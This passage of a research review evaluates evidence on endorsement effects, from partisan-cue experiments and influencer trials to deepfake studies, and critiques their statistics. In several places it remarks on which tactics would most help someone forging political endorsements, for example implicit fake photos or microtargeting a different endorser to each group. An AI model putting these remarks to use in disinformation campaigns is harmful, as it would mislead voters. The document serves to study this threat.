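*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested a 27-second YouTube advertisement edited from news clips. In it, a presenter announces that Trump is urging all Americans to get vaccinated, and Trump then recommends the vaccine in a Fox News interview. The advertisement played 11.6 million times to about 6.1 million people. The researchers chose counties where no more than half of residents were fully vaccinated and assigned about half of these counties to receive the advertisement. They then compared official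 vaccination counts in the 1,014 treated and 1,018 control counties.

They estimate that the advertisement led to 103 more vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total. The result misses the usual 5% threshold even on the more lenient one-tailed test (p = 0.097). A two-sided 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more, or from about 52,000 fewer to 260,000 more in total.

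Larsen and colleagues defend the one-tailed test by arguing that the advertisement was very unlikely to put anyone off vaccination, but other evidence makes that assumption doubtful. *Endorsements vs. information*, by researchers who worked with health authorities, reports that endorsements from partisan figures often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement polarised responses.

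The estimate also depends heavily on one statistical adjustment. In simplified form, the regression is

$$y_{it}=\gamma_i+\lambda_t+\beta\,(T_i\times A_t)+\eta\,(P_i\times A_t)+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where *y* is the number of people vaccinated in county *i* up to date *t*. The terms *γ* and *λ* allow for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. *T* marks treated counties, *A* marks dates after the campaign began, and *ε* stands for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The number of interest is *β*, which measures how much more vaccinations grew in treated counties than in control counties. The term with *P*, the county's population, allows larger counties to grow faster.

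The researchers added the population term after the campaign. Their preregistered analysis did not include it and gave a very imprecise estimate of only 9.8 vaccinations per county, according to the working-paper version (Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues, 2022). The control counties happened to have about 3,200 more residents on average, and a county gained roughly 275 more vaccinations for every 10,000 extra residents, whether or not it received the advertisement. The control counties would therefore have gained almost 90 more vaccinations each because of their size alone. This makes the correction reasonable, but it accounts for about nine-tenths of the estimated effect.

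The strength of the evidence also depends on other analytical choices. The researchers' registered method of calculating uncertainty gave a p-value below 0.01, though they preferred a more cautious method. But when they analysed vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight, they could not distinguish the effect from zero even at the 10% level.

The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. It implies one extra vaccination for about every 60 people who saw the advertisement, although many of them had presumably been vaccinated already and only about 12% of showings ran to the end. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the advertisement helped. It is even weaker evidence that Trump was the reason, because the control counties saw no advertisement. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate his influence from that of any well-made reminder.

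### Five months with a creator

An endorsement by flyer or phone call relies on trust the audience already has. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead studied what happens when people get to know someone new. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five unfamiliar creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024.

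Some participants received recommendations for progressive creators who mostly discussed politics. Others received recommendations for mostly apolitical creators, who posted about subjects such as food and fashion but occasionally made policy videos with a liberal message. A comparison group received recommendations for creators who avoided politics. The researchers sent another group fortnightly texts and emails about the same progressive issues, and gave the remaining participants nothing to follow or read.

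The main results come from participants who could take nine quizzes about their assigned creators and earn $20 for each one they passed. About 360 of these participants were assigned to each type of creator, and they watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per assigned creator.

Participants who followed either type of progressive creator ended up with policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than the comparison group's. When the researchers asked them to choose where donations should go, they also favoured liberal causes over conservative ones about 10 percentage points more often. Those who followed mostly political creators were several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The researchers found no effect on voter registration, turnout or protest. The texts and emails generally had smaller effects than the creators, but they also required much less attention, so the difference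 does not isolate the effect of a trusted messenger.

Part of the 0.1 SD gap arose because the comparison group moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think these participants moved because they spent more time on social media while conservative content was doing well there. If so, the gap is a fair measure of the effect of the progressive creators' content but overstates how far their followers moved to the left.

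Mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as mostly political ones, though only about 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77% for the mostly political creators. If participants watched a typical mix, those with mostly apolitical creators saw 11 to 15 political videos in all, and those with mostly political creators saw 42 to 58. Each political video from a mostly apolitical creator would then have had about four times as much effect as one from a mostly political creator.

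Chmel and colleagues attribute this to trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion seemed greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators. But political videos might add little persuasive effect after the first dozen, whoever makes them. The researchers did not vary the number of political videos separately from the type of creator, so their trial cannot distinguish these explanations.

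The results may understate creators' influence on their real fans, who follow them without payment. But real fans may also object when a creator turns to politics. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York in which loyal followers of Instagram influencers disengaged after the influencers suddenly began posting about the war between Israel and Hamas. A forged political endorsement could provoke the same reaction.

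Few of the videos in the trial endorsed a candidate. Of those from mostly apolitical creators, 0.4% advocated for a Democrat, compared with 9% of those from mostly political ones. The trial is therefore better evidence of how trusted people shape policy views than of what happens when they endorse a candidate. About a quarter of participants had dropped out by the final survey, though at similar rates across the groups.

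### Why the trials give different answers

| Trial | Contact | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alatas and colleagues | Tweets from celebrities' accounts | Likes and retweets | 72% more when the celebrity's name was visible |
| Dewan and colleagues | One doorstep visit | Stated voting intention | 6.3 points more for Yes (one-sided p = 0.047) |
| Gerber and colleagues | One recorded call | Turnout and votes | No significant effect |
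| Larsen and colleagues | A short advertisement, seen about twice | Vaccinations | 103 more per county (95% interval: −52 to 257) |
| Chmel and colleagues | Five months of videos | Policy views and turnout | Views about 0.1 SD more liberal; no detected effect on turnout |

The type of outcome explains much of the difference. Sharing a tweet takes one tap, and Twitter records every tap. Getting vaccinated takes far more effort, and the researchers could count votes and vaccinations only as totals for whole precincts or counties, where a small effect is hard to detect. The lack of clear effects on action may therefore be partly a measurement problem. Still, a name that raises sharing by 72% won't necessarily have anything like that effect on votes. For a forger, the main value of sharing is a larger audience at no extra cost.

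Lasting contact seems to persuade more reliably than a single message, but the trials can't show that trust is the reason. Chmel and colleagues' participants saw dozens of videos, while Texas voters got one call. The difference matters for the choice of forgery, because someone who copies a real person can use trust built up over years, while someone who invents a creator must first earn it, perhaps over months. The Texas trial suggests that existing trust alone is not enough, since the campaign had chosen voters who already strongly supported Perry.

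The evidence on surprising endorsers is mixed. Trump's advertisement may have worked, but the estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence. In British Columbia, people mostly saw electoral reform as a cause of the left, which made Manning and Coyne the more surprising supporters. Yet the Yes share was about 9 points higher among people who saw Suzuki or Nystrom, the two endorsers on the left. Chance may explain this gap, because the researchers made several such comparisons. The voters most open to reform may also have been on the left themselves and trusted people who shared their politics. To separate the effects of surprise and shared politics, a researcher would have to vary both while keeping the message the same, which is much easier in a survey than in a field experiment.

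## Survey and laboratory experiments with real endorsers

Survey and laboratory experiments give researchers more control than field trials, but they usually measure only how people rate a product or policy a few minutes after seeing an endorsement. Marketing researchers have mostly used them to study celebrities endorsing products, and political scientists to study party leaders endorsing policies.

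### Celebrities and products

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Researchers convert each result to standard deviations, average them with more weight on larger studies, and estimate how much the true effect varies between studies.

A meta-analysis of celebrity endorsements covers 46 experiments published up to April 2016, with 10,357 participants in total. Each experiment compared a real celebrity's endorsement with no endorsement, or with one from another source such as an expert, an ordinary consumer or a quality seal. The average effect of a celebrity endorsement across all outcomes, from attention to intention to buy, was 0.04 SD (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.17).

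That average is close to zero partly because it mixes different comparisons. People who saw a celebrity liked the product 0.24 SD more than people who saw no endorser (interval 0.04 to 0.43), but 0.44 SD less than people who saw a quality seal or an award (interval 0.07 to 0.81 less). A fraudster selling a product might therefore gain more from a fake award than from a fake celebrity endorsement. Celebrities had no detectable average effect on awareness of the product or intention to buy it, even compared with no endorser.

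Celebrity endorsements also improved attitudes towards a product, and intentions to buy it, more when the celebrity fitted the product. Relevant expertise may be one reason. Another may be that people more easily connect what they know about a celebrity with a product when the two already have something in common, as an attractive model and cosmetics do.

Effects were also larger for men than for women, for actors than for models or musicians, and for unfamiliar products than for familiar ones. Implicit endorsements, in which a celebrity merely uses the product or appears beside it, worked better than explicit recommendations. The predicted effect on attitudes is 0.90 SD (interval 0.54 to 1.25) for a male actor who fits an unfamiliar product and endorses it implicitly, and −0.96 SD for a female model who does not fit a product and endorses it explicitly.

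These two figures are much less reliable than direct experimental comparisons would be, because they are predictions from a regression across studies. The researchers knew of no experiment that had compared implicit with explicit endorsements, or one type of celebrity with another. The experiments with actors may have differed from those with models in many other ways, such as the quality of the advertisement. The regression also explained over 90% of the differences between studies, which is suspiciously high for so many characteristics and so few studies. Some of the patterns it found are therefore probably due to chance.

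If the advantage of implicit endorsements is real, a likely reason is that an open recommendation reminds people that someone is trying to persuade them. The advantage would help forgers, because a fake photograph of a singer at a candidate's party would avoid that reminder and is easier to make than a convincing speech.

### Why intending to buy is not buying

The experiments in the meta-analysis measured what people intended to do, almost always right after they saw the advertisement. Participants could say they would buy a product without having to remember it later, find it among its competitors and pay for it, as a customer must.

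Research on social media influencers suggests that intentions and purchases have different causes, so intention to buy may be a poor substitute for measuring purchases. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. Intention to buy was most strongly linked to how useful and enjoyable the posts were, while actual purchases were most strongly linked to how much the influencer communicated with followers.

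Attitudes and engagement, such as liking or commenting on a post, were instead most strongly linked to social identity, by which Pan and colleagues mean a follower's sense of belonging to the influencer's community. This differs from sharing a party or an ethnic group with an endorser, so the result is only indirect evidence about in-group endorsers. The link may not be an effect of identity either, because followers who like an influencer's recommendations may come to feel part of the community as a result.

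### Party leaders and policies

In a party-cue experiment, researchers randomly vary what they tell people about who supports a policy, then ask for their opinion of it. The effects can be very large. For one experiment in *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare. Each read a newspaper report about a proposed state welfare programme.

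One version of the programme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and provided full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. The report also said either that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the programme, or the reverse.

On a seven-point scale, liberals gave the programme an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. These differences are between 2 and 3 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the published test statistics. Whether the programme was generous or harsh had no detectable direct effect on either group's ratings.

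Cohen had made up the newspaper report, so the students were responding to false endorsements in plain text. A forged endorsement can evidently have a very large effect when nobody doubts it. But the students had little reason to doubt the report, because a researcher had given it to them, and they had no chance to look for other coverage.

The design also favoured a large effect. Cohen chose committed partisans and compared a party's support with its opposition, rather than with no stated position, so part of the difference may come from dislike of the other party. The report the students read also quoted politicians from both sides, so they received some arguments along with the cue.

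The students did not think that their party had influenced them. They rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 as a reason for their opinion, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. Self-reports can understate an endorsement's effect, as they did here, or overstate it, as polls about Winfrey's endorsement seem to have done.

Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that students of both ideologies liked a policy more when its supporters were unexpected. When Republicans were the supporters, the generous programme scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. When Democrats were the supporters, the harsh programme scored 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, although this second gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The theory of surprising endorsers predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. People may prefer moderate politicians, or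 they may read a proposal more carefully when its supporters surprise them.

### Donald Trump as the endorser

Cohen had to invent a party position that contradicted the party's usual ideology. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could use real statements, because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, Barber and Pope surveyed 1,300 Americans on subjects including abortion, guns and the minimum wage. Some people learned of a liberal statement by Trump before answering, some of a conservative one, and some answered without any mention of him.

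Many people moved toward whichever position Trump had taken. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics moved the most. So did people who called themselves conservatives, even when the position was liberal. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty shapes opinion more than ideological principle does.

In a follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) measured how large the effect was and where it weakened. First, 978 people rated how much they cared about 20 issues. Some weeks later they gave their positions, with a liberal cue from Trump, a conservative cue or no cue, chosen at random for each issue. Support for the liberal position scored 1, opposition −1 and "don't know" 0.

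| Cue from Trump | Republicans who cared "not at all" | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Conservative | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 people switching from opposing a policy to supporting it. The liberal cue thus moved a noticeable minority of Republicans on the issues they cared about most, and somewhat more on the issues they cared about least. The estimates in the "not at all" column are less certain, because only 3% of answers were "not at all" and the estimates rely on a straight line fitted through all the answers.

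The liberal cue also had larger estimated effects than the conservative one, as expected if surprising endorsements are more informative. But a Republican who already held the conservative position could not move any further towards it on this scale. This limited the effect the conservative cue could have, so the comparison is not a fair test of whether surprising endorsements have larger effects.

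Barber and Pope acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people were following Trump or his party. The distinction matters for forgery because a party's logo is easier to imitate than a president's voice. In a 2015 survey experiment in Spain, cues from parties and their leaders had similar effects, so a forger may often need only the party's name.

### When the leader and the arguments disagree

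Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, found that learning their party leader's opposing position did not make partisans less receptive to persuasive messages. Cohen's result, by contrast, suggests that people stop thinking about a policy once they know where their party stands. The 2023 experiment tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues, far more than earlier experiments of this kind. The leader was Donald Trump for people who had voted for him in 2020 and Joe Biden for people who had voted for Biden.

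Each participant rated their opinions on five of the issues on a seven-point scale. One issue was whether the military should be allowed to use techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters learned that Trump supported this. Some read a paragraph about a Senate report that said such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Others saw both or neither.

A simplified model of the results is

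$$\text{opinion}=a+bL+cM+kLM$$

where *L* is 1 for people who learned the leader's position and 0 for everyone else, and *M* is 1 for people who read the opposing arguments. The leader's effect is *b* and the effect of the arguments is *c*. The number that tests for blind loyalty is *k*, which measures how much the effect of the arguments changes when people know that their leader disagrees.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that arguments changed people's opinions by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader took the other side. This held across issues and demographic groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average support for a policy is 4.0, that the leader's backing raises it to 4.5 and that opposing arguments lower it to 3.7. If people give full weight to both, as the finding suggests, support among those who saw both should be 4.2, rather than the 4.5 expected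 if loyalty made them ignore the arguments.

The leader's position often had a larger effect than the arguments did. In an earlier experiment with 4,019 American adults, support for a proposed military intervention rose by 12% to 22% when both parties backed the intervention instead of opposing it, while different reasons and casualty forecasts moved support by 5% to 12%. The gap depends on how strong the arguments are, however, and it is possible to make a stronger case than a few sentences about casualties.

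In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reproduced the main findings, which also held up under several further tests. This kind of check can reveal errors and findings that depend on particular statistical choices, but it cannot show whether different arguments would have worked as well.

A press release, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), mentions another limit. Participants learned only the leader's position, whereas in ordinary life partisan media add justifications and talking points. A forged video could also include some of these.

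If the effects of endorsements and arguments simply add up, a forged video endorsing a bad policy should do little to weaken arguments against that policy. Opponents who cannot prove that the video is fake can still criticize the policy, though they may need several good arguments to cancel out one endorsement.

### Copying the leader or learning from the cue

A voter may follow a leader out of loyalty, or because they reason that a policy this leader supports is probably a good one. The press release favours the second explanation and describes party cues as useful information, but the additive pattern is consistent with both.

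One way to separate the explanations is to tell people more about the policy. If a cue works as information, it should matter less to people who already know what the policy would do. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about the policy weakened the effect of the party cue, but encouraging people to think harder did not. A voter who thinks harder but knows nothing else about the policy still has little besides the endorsement to go on.

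This finding seems to conflict with the additive result. If *k* is zero, neither the arguments nor the leader should weaken the other's influence. The kind of information may explain the difference. A paragraph against waterboarding gives people another reason to oppose something they already understand, while a description of an unfamiliar policy replaces the guess they would otherwise base on their party's position. No one has shown that this is the explanation, and the two sets of experiments may also have differed in how small an interaction they could detect.

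Other results look more like copying. Barber and Pope's question stated the full policy, a minimum wage above $10 an hour, but conservatives still moved towards it when they learned that Trump supported it. They might have inferred that it would do less harm to business than they had thought. It seems at least as likely that some of them wanted to agree with Trump, or to show support for him in a survey where their answer had no consequences.

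Copying a party's position and learning from it may also be hard to separate. In a later experiment, Cohen found that a party's position changed what people assumed a policy would do and which moral values they thought it served. Someone who starts by trusting the party can end up with sincere reasons of their own for their view. Those reasons could remain after the person learns that an endorsement was fake, which would make the effect of a forgery harder to correct.

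How long these effects last also matters. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt distinguish between learning, which persists, and a brief priming effect that disappears moments after the survey. Priming would not help a forger who released a fake endorsement a month before an election, but it might help one who reached voters outside the polling station.

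### Party leaders compared with celebrities

Political scientists and campaigners often assume that a leader from a voter's own side has more influence than a celebrity, and the experiments make this plausible for policy questions without establishing it. The experiments compared different endorsers and used different questions.

| Evidence | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of celebrities | Celebrity or no endorser | Attitude to a product | 0.24 SD |
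| Cohen | Own party supports or opposes | Support for a welfare policy, 1 to 7 | 2.3 points for liberals, 2.8 for conservatives |
| Barber and Pope (2023) | Liberal cue from Trump or no cue | Republicans' position on issues they cared about most, −1 to 1 | 0.22 |

Cohen's effect is by far the largest, but it compares support with opposition, while the figures for celebrities and Trump compare an endorser with no endorser. Those two figures are close. A typical celebrity's effect on attitudes to a product is 0.24 SD. Trump's effect is 0.22 on a score that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Such a score has an SD of at most 1, so his effect is at least 0.22 SD and probably not much more.

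Equal measured effects do not show that celebrities and party leaders are equally influential. Many of the celebrity experiments used products that participants had never heard of, and it is easier to change an opinion on an unknown shampoo than on immigration or guns. On the same contested policy, party leaders would probably be more persuasive than celebrities. A primary may be an exception, because both candidates belong to the same party, so a party cue doesn't help voters choose between them.

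An endorser's effect also depends on the audience, since a party leader is an in-group endorser for only part of the country. In the vaccination experiments in *Endorsements vs. information*, partisan endorsements often backfired, while guidance from experts and nonpartisan information often raised people's willingness to get vaccinated and rarely divided them by party. A celebrity with fans in both parties could therefore do better than a party leader in front of a mixed audience, even with a smaller effect on any one group. A forger who can send each group a different endorser avoids this tradeoff.

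Experiments with celebrities and candidates would be the most direct evidence, but researchers had run few. The celebrity meta-analysis, which searched the literature up to 2016, concluded that the effect of celebrities on voting was still understudied. Most of its experiments were about commercial products, so neither its average nor its figure of 0.90 SD is strong evidence about elections.

Some of the apparent advantage of in-group endorsers also arises because studies ask about the endorser instead of the policy. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment that randomly varied several features of a message about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, including whether the messenger belonged to the participant's party. On scales from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party about 1.0 point more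 than one from the other party, and Democrats about 1.3 points more. A messenger from the participant's own party raised support for the technology by only about 0.4 points in both groups.

The gain in support was thus about a third of the gain in trust. A study that measured only trust would have made shared party membership look three times as persuasive as it was. Part of the gap between the two messengers may also come from distrust of opponents, because the comparison messenger belonged to the other party.

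A fair comparison of endorsers would keep the policy, audience and script the same and change only the speaker. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) ran part of this test by having a voice actor record presidents' speeches on immigration word for word, so that some listeners heard them without the president's voice. Adding a celebrity's voice to that design once required the celebrity's cooperation, but researchers can now use voice cloning to produce the same script in any speaker's voice.

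## Experiments with AI-made speakers

Researchers can now make any speaker appear to read any script, but few have used this to study endorsements. Most experiments with AI-made speakers test whether people can spot a fake, or how much a fake damages the politician it shows. The few that test whether an artificial speaker can win support for something other than itself mostly use speakers nobody has heard of.

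### Invented supporters of Cape independence

The experiment closest to a synthetic endorsement is Wack and Parry's study of the campaign for the Western Cape to leave South Africa. They used DeepReel, a commercial service that generates talking avatars, to recreate an advertisement that a pro-independence group released before the 2024 election. The avatar was a White man, a Black man or a man of colour (in South Africa an official category separate from Black), and each version read the same text in front of a blue background.

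Wack and Parry recruited 1,025 residents of the province and analysed the answers of 875, of whom 441 were Black, 283 were people of colour and 151 were White. They randomly assigned 745 of the 875 to watch one of the videos and 130 to watch nothing. Everyone then estimated how many of 100 residents would vote for independence, and rated their warmth towards the movement from 0 to 100. Among those who watched nothing, average warmth was 65 for White participants, 42 for people of colour and 31 for Black participants, so Black voters were the group the campaign most needed to win over.

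The table shows the estimated gains in points out of 100, with 95% intervals. The figures are approximate conversions of the standardised coefficients (β) that Wack and Parry report.

| Comparison | Perceived public support | Own warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Black speaker instead of White speaker | 4 (−1 to 9) | 5 (−1 to 11) |
| Speaker of the participant's own ethnicity instead of another, all participants | 3 (−2 to 7) | 2 (−3 to 7) |
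| Black speaker instead of another, Black participants only | 7 (1 to 13) | 7 (−1 to 15) |

Only one of the six results is statistically significant. Black participants who saw the Black speaker thought that independence had more public support than those who saw one of the other two speakers (β = 0.12, p = 0.028). Their own warmth towards the movement rose by about the same amount, but chance could more easily explain that result (β = 0.10, p = 0.065). The two estimates are almost the same, and the experiment can't show whether an invented Black supporter affects Black voters' own beliefs differently from their beliefs about public opinion.

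The significant result is also weak evidence. Even if the speaker's ethnicity had no effect, six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The sample was small too. Wack and Parry calculate that with 497 people they could reliably detect a β of about 0.13 or more. Only about 360 of the Black participants watched a video, so by the same reasoning the effect among them would have to be at least about 0.15 to be reliably detected. In a study this small, an estimate often reaches significance only because chance has inflated it, so the true effect is probably below 7 points.

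Wack and Parry claim more in their abstract than they found. They write that speakers of the audience's own ethnicity are "more effective at mobilizing both personal and perceptions of societal support", although only perceived support rose significantly, and only among Black participants. They also write that such speakers reduce scepticism towards AI-assisted campaigns, although they found no detectable difference in how strongly people suspected AI when the speaker shared their ethnicity (p = 0.83). They did find, in an exploratory analysis, that people who rated their own AI skills highly were more suspicious of the video, and that this link was weaker when the speaker shared their ethnicity.

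Most participants probably suspected that the speaker was artificial. When asked at the end how likely it was that the video was AI-made, they answered 2.84 on average, on a scale from 0 ("very unlikely") to 4 ("very likely"). Half of them had seen a label saying it was AI-made, though the labels had no detectable effect on support. So if the Black speaker persuaded anyone, he may have done so without passing for a real supporter. Viewers could have seen him, like an actor in an ordinary advertisement, as a sign of whom the campaign wanted to attract. A speaker whom everyone took for a real resident might have been more persuasive.

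Wack and Parry compared artificial speakers only with each other. Their results show what a shared ethnicity might add to a message. They would have needed to test the same message without a speaker to measure the endorsement premium, and with a real speaker to measure the forgery gap.

### Real and AI-made videos about a ballot measure

Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University compared real speakers with AI-made ones in an experiment reported in June 2026. They conclude in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* that deepfakes influenced potential voters "just as effectively as real media".

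The 632 participants first said how they would vote on an invented federal housing assistance measure. Each then watched one of four videos and answered again. One real video and one AI-made video supported the measure, and one of each opposed it. According to TechBuzz News (2026), the team filmed two researchers reading the same script and used AI to replace one researcher's face and voice with the other's. The work took a weekend on an old student laptop.

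Participants did not know at first that the study was about deepfakes. When the researchers told them that their video might have been made by AI, only 16.4% of those who had watched a deepfake identified it, and 58.7% thought it was real. People who had watched a genuine video were right far more often, but mainly because most people guessed "real" whichever kind they had seen. Across both groups, 56.5% guessed "real" and 19.3% guessed "deepfake". If the groups were the same size, about 54% of those who had watched a genuine video called it real and about 22% called it fake. Participants therefore called genuine videos fake slightly more often than they did deepfakes.

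This is good evidence that people could not tell the videos apart, but the evidence that the videos were equally persuasive is much weaker. Amacher and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in opinion change between people who watched real videos and those who watched deepfakes, and they take this to mean that the two had the same effect. But a study can also miss a difference because it has too few participants or measures the wrong thing.

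About 158 people watched each video. Even if the real and AI-made versions had produced exactly the same average change, a 95% interval for the difference would have run from about −0.22 to 0.22 SD. Combining the videos for and against the measure would narrow it to about −0.16 to 0.16. Those are large margins when a typical celebrity improves attitudes to a product by 0.24 SD and five months of progressive creators' videos shifted policy views by 0.1 SD. (The comparison is rough, because the SD here is that of changes in opinion, which usually vary less than opinions themselves.)

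If a real video shifted opinion by 0.2 SD and a deepfake by only 0.1 SD, the most likely result of a study this size would still be "no significant difference". The study would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, even with the videos combined.

The comparison is even harder to interpret because of how the team measured opinion change. They subtracted each person's first answer from the second and took the absolute value, which discards the direction of the change. For example, 100 people might watch each version of a video supporting the measure, with 40 in each group moving one step on the scale. After the real video, 35 move towards supporting the measure and 5 move away from it. After the deepfake, 20 move each way. The average absolute change is 0.4 steps for both, even though only the real video increased support overall.

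People also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and an absolute value counts this as opinion change. A group that watched no video would have shown how much of the measured change came from this. Without one, the experiment can't establish that either type of video persuaded anyone, and two videos that persuaded no one would also have appeared equally effective.

The team's conclusion may still be right. If viewers can't distinguish a deepfake from a real video and both speakers give the same arguments, there is little reason for one to persuade more than the other. But this reasoning applies best to unknown speakers. The researchers in the videos had no public reputation that a deepfake could exploit, so any persuasion came mainly from the script. A viewer who sees Taylor Swift endorse a candidate knows what she has said before and can look for news coverage,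 which gives a real endorsement an advantage over a fake one, however realistic the fake looks.

### Fakes that damage a politician

In most other deepfake experiments, the fake shows a politician saying or doing something disgraceful. These experiments help us judge forged endorsements mainly because several compare video with plain text, which tests whether AI makes a false claim more convincing.

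One of the larger tests dates from autumn 2020, when convincing deepfakes were much harder to make. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made their own deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. Their two experiments had 5,724 participants, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Participants found the deepfakes about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. The videos worsened opinions of the politician they depicted, but about as much as other fake news and conventional attack advertisements did.

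In a separate task, participants often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Voters might likewise dismiss a genuine endorsement that embarrassed their side.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reports an Irish experiment in which researchers asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. They then compared the deepfakes' effects on 443 people with those of the same false stories in text and synthetic audio. In some cases the deepfakes reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that 6% of participants remembered a made-up event after reading about it, compared with 14% after audio or video. Overall, though, the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than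 text.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on the advantage of video. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake evidence that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos substantially damaged attitudes and voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. Whether Dan had used AI or conventional editing made no difference, which suggests that the advantage came from video in general.

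Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, got a less clear-cut result with 982 Americans. They compared false text, AI-made still images and real videos taken out of context about the disappearance of flight MH370 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Pictures were not generally more credible than text. The videos were more credible, but only on Ukraine.

These results don't support a general rule that a forged video persuades more than a false sentence. The effect of video probably depends on the subject. A video of a politician taking a bribe supplies evidence that a written accusation lacks, whereas the sentence "Taylor Swift supports Trump" already conveys most of what a video of her endorsement would. Video may add less to an endorsement than to a scandal, though it could still make the endorsement easier to believe.

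### Why damage is a poor guide to endorsement

A fake endorsement needs viewers to keep their good opinion of the person in the video and extend it to a candidate, policy or product, whereas a fake meant to damage a politician succeeds as soon as viewers think less of that politician. An experiment that measures only damage to a politician's reputation can't show how much a fake endorsement would persuade people, and the two effects may even work against each other.

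In a 2021 experiment, Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested deepfakes on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands (described in Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). In the American video, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch video, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration. Other participants watched a genuine political address.

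People found the fakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The politicians' own supporters lowered their opinions the most. Pelosi's apparent sympathy did not increase Americans' support for the riot. By the end of the week, most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded.

The Pelosi video was in effect a forged endorsement from a surprising figure, and it failed to increase support for the riot. Her support for the rioters was so unexpected that people probably suspected a forgery. The video also hurt her reputation most among her own supporters, who were the people most likely to follow her lead. Because it lowered her ratings without raising support for the riot, a researcher who measured only one of these outcomes would have misjudged the deepfake's effect.

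Extreme fakes like these are a hard test of whether a fake can persuade. Pelosi had condemned the riot, and the researchers used voice actors and left some visual glitches in the videos. A milder forgery, such as a popular senator backing a little-known candidate from the same party, would give viewers less reason for doubt and be less likely to offend the senator's supporters. But viewers would also learn less from it, because they would already expect the senator to back the party's candidate.

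Even viewers who think a plausible deepfake is real may not accept what the speaker says. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber asked 601 people to explain in their own words their reactions to three deepfakes. Those who distrusted the plausible one mostly said the politician seemed insincere. This would be a serious obstacle for an endorsement, since viewers could believe that a politician really made the statement but did so for money or career reasons.

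Two other experiments suggest that a fake's effects can reach beyond the person it shows. One of them, *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes*, tested a damaging deepfake of a politician. Among the voters its content particularly targeted, attitudes towards both the politician and his party worsened, although this group was much smaller than the researchers had expected. Voters already connect a politician with his party, so damage can easily spread from one to the other, but a forged endorsement has to create a new connection and make it count in the candidate's favour.

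The other, *Beyond Credibility* (2025), tested three kinds of misleading video in an experiment with 802 people. All three showed the same politician with the same false message, but one was a deepfake, one a crude edit and one a genuine video in a false context. Participants found the deepfake and the crude edit unconvincing, yet both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician. A forged endorsement could similarly leave some people with the impression that Swift supports Trump, even if they doubted the picture when they saw it. The experiment did not test whether that impression would then help Trump.

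### Forged faces in advertising

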